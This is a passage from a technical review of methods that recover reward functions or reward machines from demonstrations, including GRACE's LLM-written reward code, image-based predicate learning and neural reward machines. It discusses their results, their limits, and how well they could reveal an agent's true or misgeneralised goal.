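There are also two reasons for caution about the perfect accuracy. First, episodes in BabyAI end when the agent succeeds, and Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each demonstration as an expert state. This gives the search the exact moment the agent reached its goal, which an investigator watching an unfamiliar agent may not know. Second, nearly all the other states come from an untrained agent that wanders about, so a function can pass the test while rewarding the wrong goal. In the two-door task, the language model often wrote a function that didn't check which door the agent opened first. In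 the two-ball task, it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. An untrained agent would rarely do either of these things, so its trajectories rarely expose the mistake. The researchers note that adding a relevant counterexample easily fixes such errors, but someone has to suspect the error before they can choose the counterexample.

### Results on simulated robots

MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robots whose states and actions are continuous. The researchers trained agents on four robots and measured how much of the true reward the agents earned, averaged over five runs.

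| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

On the first three robots, code did about as well as the neural networks, although the Walker results varied by around 600 between runs. On Humanoid, which has the largest state, code did clearly worse than both, so *GRACE* overstates its results in claiming that code matches or beats the baselines on all tasks. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble interpreting the long lists of numbers that describe such a state. Elsewhere, the model had written a helper function to look for useful differences by comparing the average and spread of each number in expert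 and non-expert states.

The paper lists "limited scalability to high-dimensional state spaces" as a key limitation of its method. Its example is the instruction "navigate to the cat". Nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises a cat in an image, but a neural network can learn to do it.

### Results on a phone

The phone experiment is a smaller step away from grid worlds than it sounds, because its reward function did not have to interpret images. Sapora and colleagues took human demonstrations from a dataset of Android use, with 12 for setting a timer and eight each for running and pausing a stopwatch. About 800 trajectories, mostly from other apps such as the calculator and calendar, served as non-expert data. The language model saw both the screen image and an XML description, which lists buttons and text by name, but the reward function could read only the XML. Android's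 developers had already done the work of identifying what was on the screen, so the function could search for the word "Timer" instead of recognising a timer tab.

The timer function gives 0.2 for being on the right tab and up to 0.7 more for typing correct digits. It gives 100 once the digits match the requested time, even if the timer isn't running. The user could have wanted the timer only set or also started, and the language model chose between these two goals in a code comment.

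The researchers then trained a vision-language model on three clock tasks, using either GRACE's rewards or the true reward. The vertical axis of their plot runs from 0.68 to 0.72, so training on either reward raised the average success rate by at most four percentage points. The result is compatible with GRACE having found good rewards, but it is a weak test of them because the agent was already succeeding most of the time before this training.

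The search also had help in the Android runs, where the researchers let the language model discard demonstration states it judged unnecessary for the task. They prompted it to read the user's instruction and pick out the states where the goal had been reached. The search then looked for code that separates those states from the rest. To that extent, the program reproduces the model's judgement of when the instruction has been carried out.

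### How much the language model already knew

A search that writes 220 lines of working code in a couple of thousand attempts must be drawing on knowledge from outside the demonstrations. That knowledge may be general, such as how to write Python and what a door is, or the model may have seen these benchmarks and their rewards during training.

Some of the evidence suggests that the model learned from the data. With eight non-expert trajectories per level, average accuracy in the mazes rose from 0.59 with one demonstration to 0.70 with two, 0.81 with four and 1.0 with eight. A model that recalled each level's reward wouldn't have needed the extra demonstrations. An early version of one maze function also had the wrong numbers for some colours and no entry for boxes. By the tenth iteration, the model had used the function's errors to correct both.

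To address the worry about memorisation, Sapora and colleagues designed three levels whose rewards appear in no public code (marked "new" in the table). The reward functions were highly accurate on these levels too, but the trained agents provide little further evidence. No agent could sort the balls, and even with the environment's own reward, agents failed to place an object between two others about 91% of the time. Only the matching-door level could have shown a difference, and GRACE did less than half as well on it.

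The new levels also use BabyAI's usual objects, colours and instructions, so they test whether the model has memorised the reward for a particular level, not how much prior knowledge of BabyAI helps. A stricter test would shuffle the numbers that represent objects and colours and replace the words in the instructions with meaningless ones. Hopper comes closest, because the researchers gave the model no description of the environment. But the experiments include no program search without a language model, so they can't show how much of the reduction in search comes from the model's prior knowledge and how much from feedback.

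This knowledge has a drawback for someone looking for rival goals. In the runs that cover several levels at once, the reward function reads the instruction as well as the state. A model given "go to the red cross" will naturally write a reward for reaching the red cross, even where "reach crosses" fits the data equally well, as in Brown and Young's training mazes. A language model is likely to propose the goal a sensible person would have intended, and a misgeneralised goal is by definition a different one. The investigator could hide the instruction and ask the model for several different functions that all fit. She could also keep every perfect scorer in the final population of 20, whereas GRACE returns only the best. This would give her more rivals to test but, as with any sampler, would not let her rule any out.

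### Hand-coded detectors for a camera

A reward program can stay short in a visual environment if a separate component turns images into predicates. Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020) did this in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*, with a simulated robot arm that has to put a red, a green and a blue block into their places in a container. They wrote detectors for 15 predicates, five for each block, recording whether it is in the gripper, on the table or in one of the three places.

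To build the reward machine, their program runs the detectors on each demonstration. Every combination of features that occurs becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if one follows the other in some demonstration. The final combination is the goal. This requires no search and negligible computation, but the machine covers only what the demonstrator did. The 15 features allow 32,768 combinations, of which 73 are physically possible if the gripper holds one block at a time and each place has room for one. The demonstrations always placed red first, then green, then blue, which takes six moves and passes through seven of the 73 combinations.

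The demonstrations alone don't show whether the order matters. Camacho and colleagues assume it doesn't, because the goal in their construction depends only on the present state. This assumption is reasonable for people who chose the task themselves and want to train a robot to do it.

The published version, *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* by Camacho, Varley and colleagues, shows how much the predicates help a learner. When the robot had to stack one red block on another, a standard learner that saw only the image often couldn't tell whether to pick up a block or put one down. Telling the learner which node it was in solved the problem. The earlier version reports that the same kind of network easily learned to classify the images when people supplied the categories. In the three-block task, the full method needed 2,000 training steps, while a learner that received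 the same rewards without the nodes needed 10,000.

### Predicates from clusters of images

In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens removed the hand-coded detectors. Their tasks also involve a simulated arm and two or three blocks. The method has four steps:

1. A camera records the demonstrations, and an image network that others had trained on everyday photographs turns each frame into a list of features.
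2. A clustering algorithm finds groups of similar frames. The assumption is that an expert spends more time at subgoals, such as two blocks neatly stacked, than anywhere in between.
3. Each group becomes a node and a predicate. The predicate is true if the current image is close enough to a typical frame from the group.
4. The method connects nodes that follow each other in the demonstrations and gives rewards for getting closer to the last one.

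The program found the correct machine for all five tasks, using one to six demonstrations for each. Agents trained on these machines placed the blocks about as accurately as agents that had the true machine and knew the exact position of every block. Sometimes an agent placed a block correctly but the predicate did not become true, so the agent was stuck in its node until the episode ended.

Although nobody named the predicates in advance, the researchers still influenced them by tuning three settings for each task, including how close an image must be to count as a match and how many frames make a cluster. One of the settings ranged from 15 to 110 frames. An investigator can tell when the settings are good if she already knows the right machine. Otherwise, different settings may give her different machines, with no obvious way to choose between them. The clusters also show only goals at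 which an agent lingers. A robot that avoids touching the red block would produce no cluster for that goal, because avoiding the block doesn't require it to stop anywhere in particular.

The machines are small, and the number of nodes depends on the number of arrangements. When an arm may place three blocks in any order, there are eight combinations of blocks already placed and six possible orders. The researchers used six demonstrations. Five blocks would give 32 combinations and 120 orders.

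Both this construction and the one by Camacho and colleagues choose the next node from the latest label alone. They work for block arrangements because one picture shows all the progress so far. They can't represent the patrol task, because the histories B and AB end with the same label and so would lead to the same node. To work from images, these methods exclude goals that depend on the past, which are the main reason for using reward machines.

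### Learning the labels from rewards

Neural reward machines can keep track of the past in visual environments, but they need a person to supply the automaton. In *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), a neural network learns which images match which of the automaton's symbols. The task might be to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a world that is still a grid.

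The method makes this learnable by replacing definite nodes with probabilities. If the network thinks that the agent is 90% likely to be at the door and 10% likely to be at the lava, the machine moves to the door's node with probability 0.9 and to the lava's with 0.1. In symbols,

q(t) = Σ pⱼ(t) × q(t − 1)Tⱼ

where q(t) lists the probabilities of the nodes at step t, pⱼ(t) is the probability of symbol j and Tⱼ is the table of transitions for that symbol. A small change in the network now changes the predicted reward only slightly, so gradient descent can reduce the difference between predicted and actual rewards. This is the gradient that ordinary program search lacks.

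The actual rewards have to be informative. If the agent earns a reward only after visiting all three objects, its failures give no information about what it has seen. The researchers therefore gave it intermediate rewards that distinguished four stages of progress among the machine's eight nodes. Agents trained this way did nearly as well as agents that knew the correct labels from the start.

Even unlimited data can leave the labels ambiguous. When the order doesn't matter, the network can label the door "lava" and the lava "door" without ever predicting a wrong reward. For tasks without objects to avoid, the researchers found an average of about 27 ways to assign the symbols that always give the same rewards, including the correct one. Tasks with such objects had about six. Their algorithm found these assignments in less than a second, while trying every assignment took around seven minutes.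 The assignments all describe the same goal, since the rewards are the same in every situation. But a person reading the machine could be wrong about which object each symbol stands for, and would have to look at the images to find out.

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, let gradient descent learn the automaton as well. They gave the program the true number of symbols, five, and allowed either five nodes or 30. The trained agents generally did better than agents with a standard neural memory, and the number of nodes made little difference. This is convenient for training, but it means an investigator can infer little about the task's complexity from the size of the learned machine. A table with 30 nodes and five symbols has 150 entries, which allows about 10²²¹ machines, and gradient descent returns one of them without ruling out any other.

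*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to learn the labels for many temporal-logic tasks. It also addresses their difficulty with rare rewards, but the formulas are again given.

### Methods that already know the goal

Neural reward machines learn from the rewards an agent receives, not from its behaviour alone, so they don't solve the inverse problem. The same distinction applies to reward code written by language models. The best-known example is Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes a reward function and improves it after seeing how well a trained agent performs. Sapora and colleagues point out that Eureka measures performance with the true reward, and that another system, Reward-as-Code, needs a description of the task or its goal states. The successes of these systems show that language models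 can write useful rewards for goals people have already specified, but they aren't evidence that the models can work out an agent's goal by watching it.

Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, also start from goals a person wrote in ordinary language, but part of their method could help with the inverse problem. They aim to turn long lists of numbers from a physics simulation into events such as "ball rolls over obstacle". A person or a language model proposes names for the events, and an evolutionary search with a language model writes a short program to detect each one. They tested this on two sets of physical puzzles and a pool game, with a separate library of detectors for each.

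The search scores detectors without any examples of correct detections to learn from. A detector scores higher if it fires in similar patterns when two simulations are physically similar, and if it differs from those already in the library. It scores lower if it is long or slow. The score doesn't test whether a detector called "bounce" responds to bounces. The name affects the search only through what the language model writes, although a later step adjusts the detectors' weights using written summaries of 20 simulations. An investigator who built reward programs from such a library would need to check the names before relying on them.

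Detectors like these could fill the gap that GRACE leaves. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the language model call a set of trained image recognisers, so it would only have to write the logic that combines them. The reward for "navigate to the cat" would then be a few lines of code, but the difficult part, recognising the cat, would happen inside a recogniser that people can't read.

The table shows who chose the vocabulary in each case.

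| Work | What it learns from | Who chose the vocabulary | Size of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, phone timer | demonstrations and the instruction | the language model, from names in the XML | about 220 lines |
| Camacho and colleagues | demonstrations | the researchers, with 15 features | seven nodes along the demonstrated path |
| *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* | demonstrations | a clustering algorithm that the researchers tuned | eight nodes for three blocks in any order |
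| *Neural Reward Machines* | rewards and a given automaton | the researchers | eight nodes in the example |
| Dewidar and Umili | rewards | a neural network, with the number of symbols given | five or 30 nodes |
| Memery and Subr | simulations and a stated goal | a person or a language model | one short detector per event |

Only the first three infer a reward from behaviour. In all three, the demonstrators were people or programs doing the intended task, so a method could succeed by finding the obvious goal. None of these experiments includes an agent that had learned a different goal, such as going to any cross when its instructions mention a red one.
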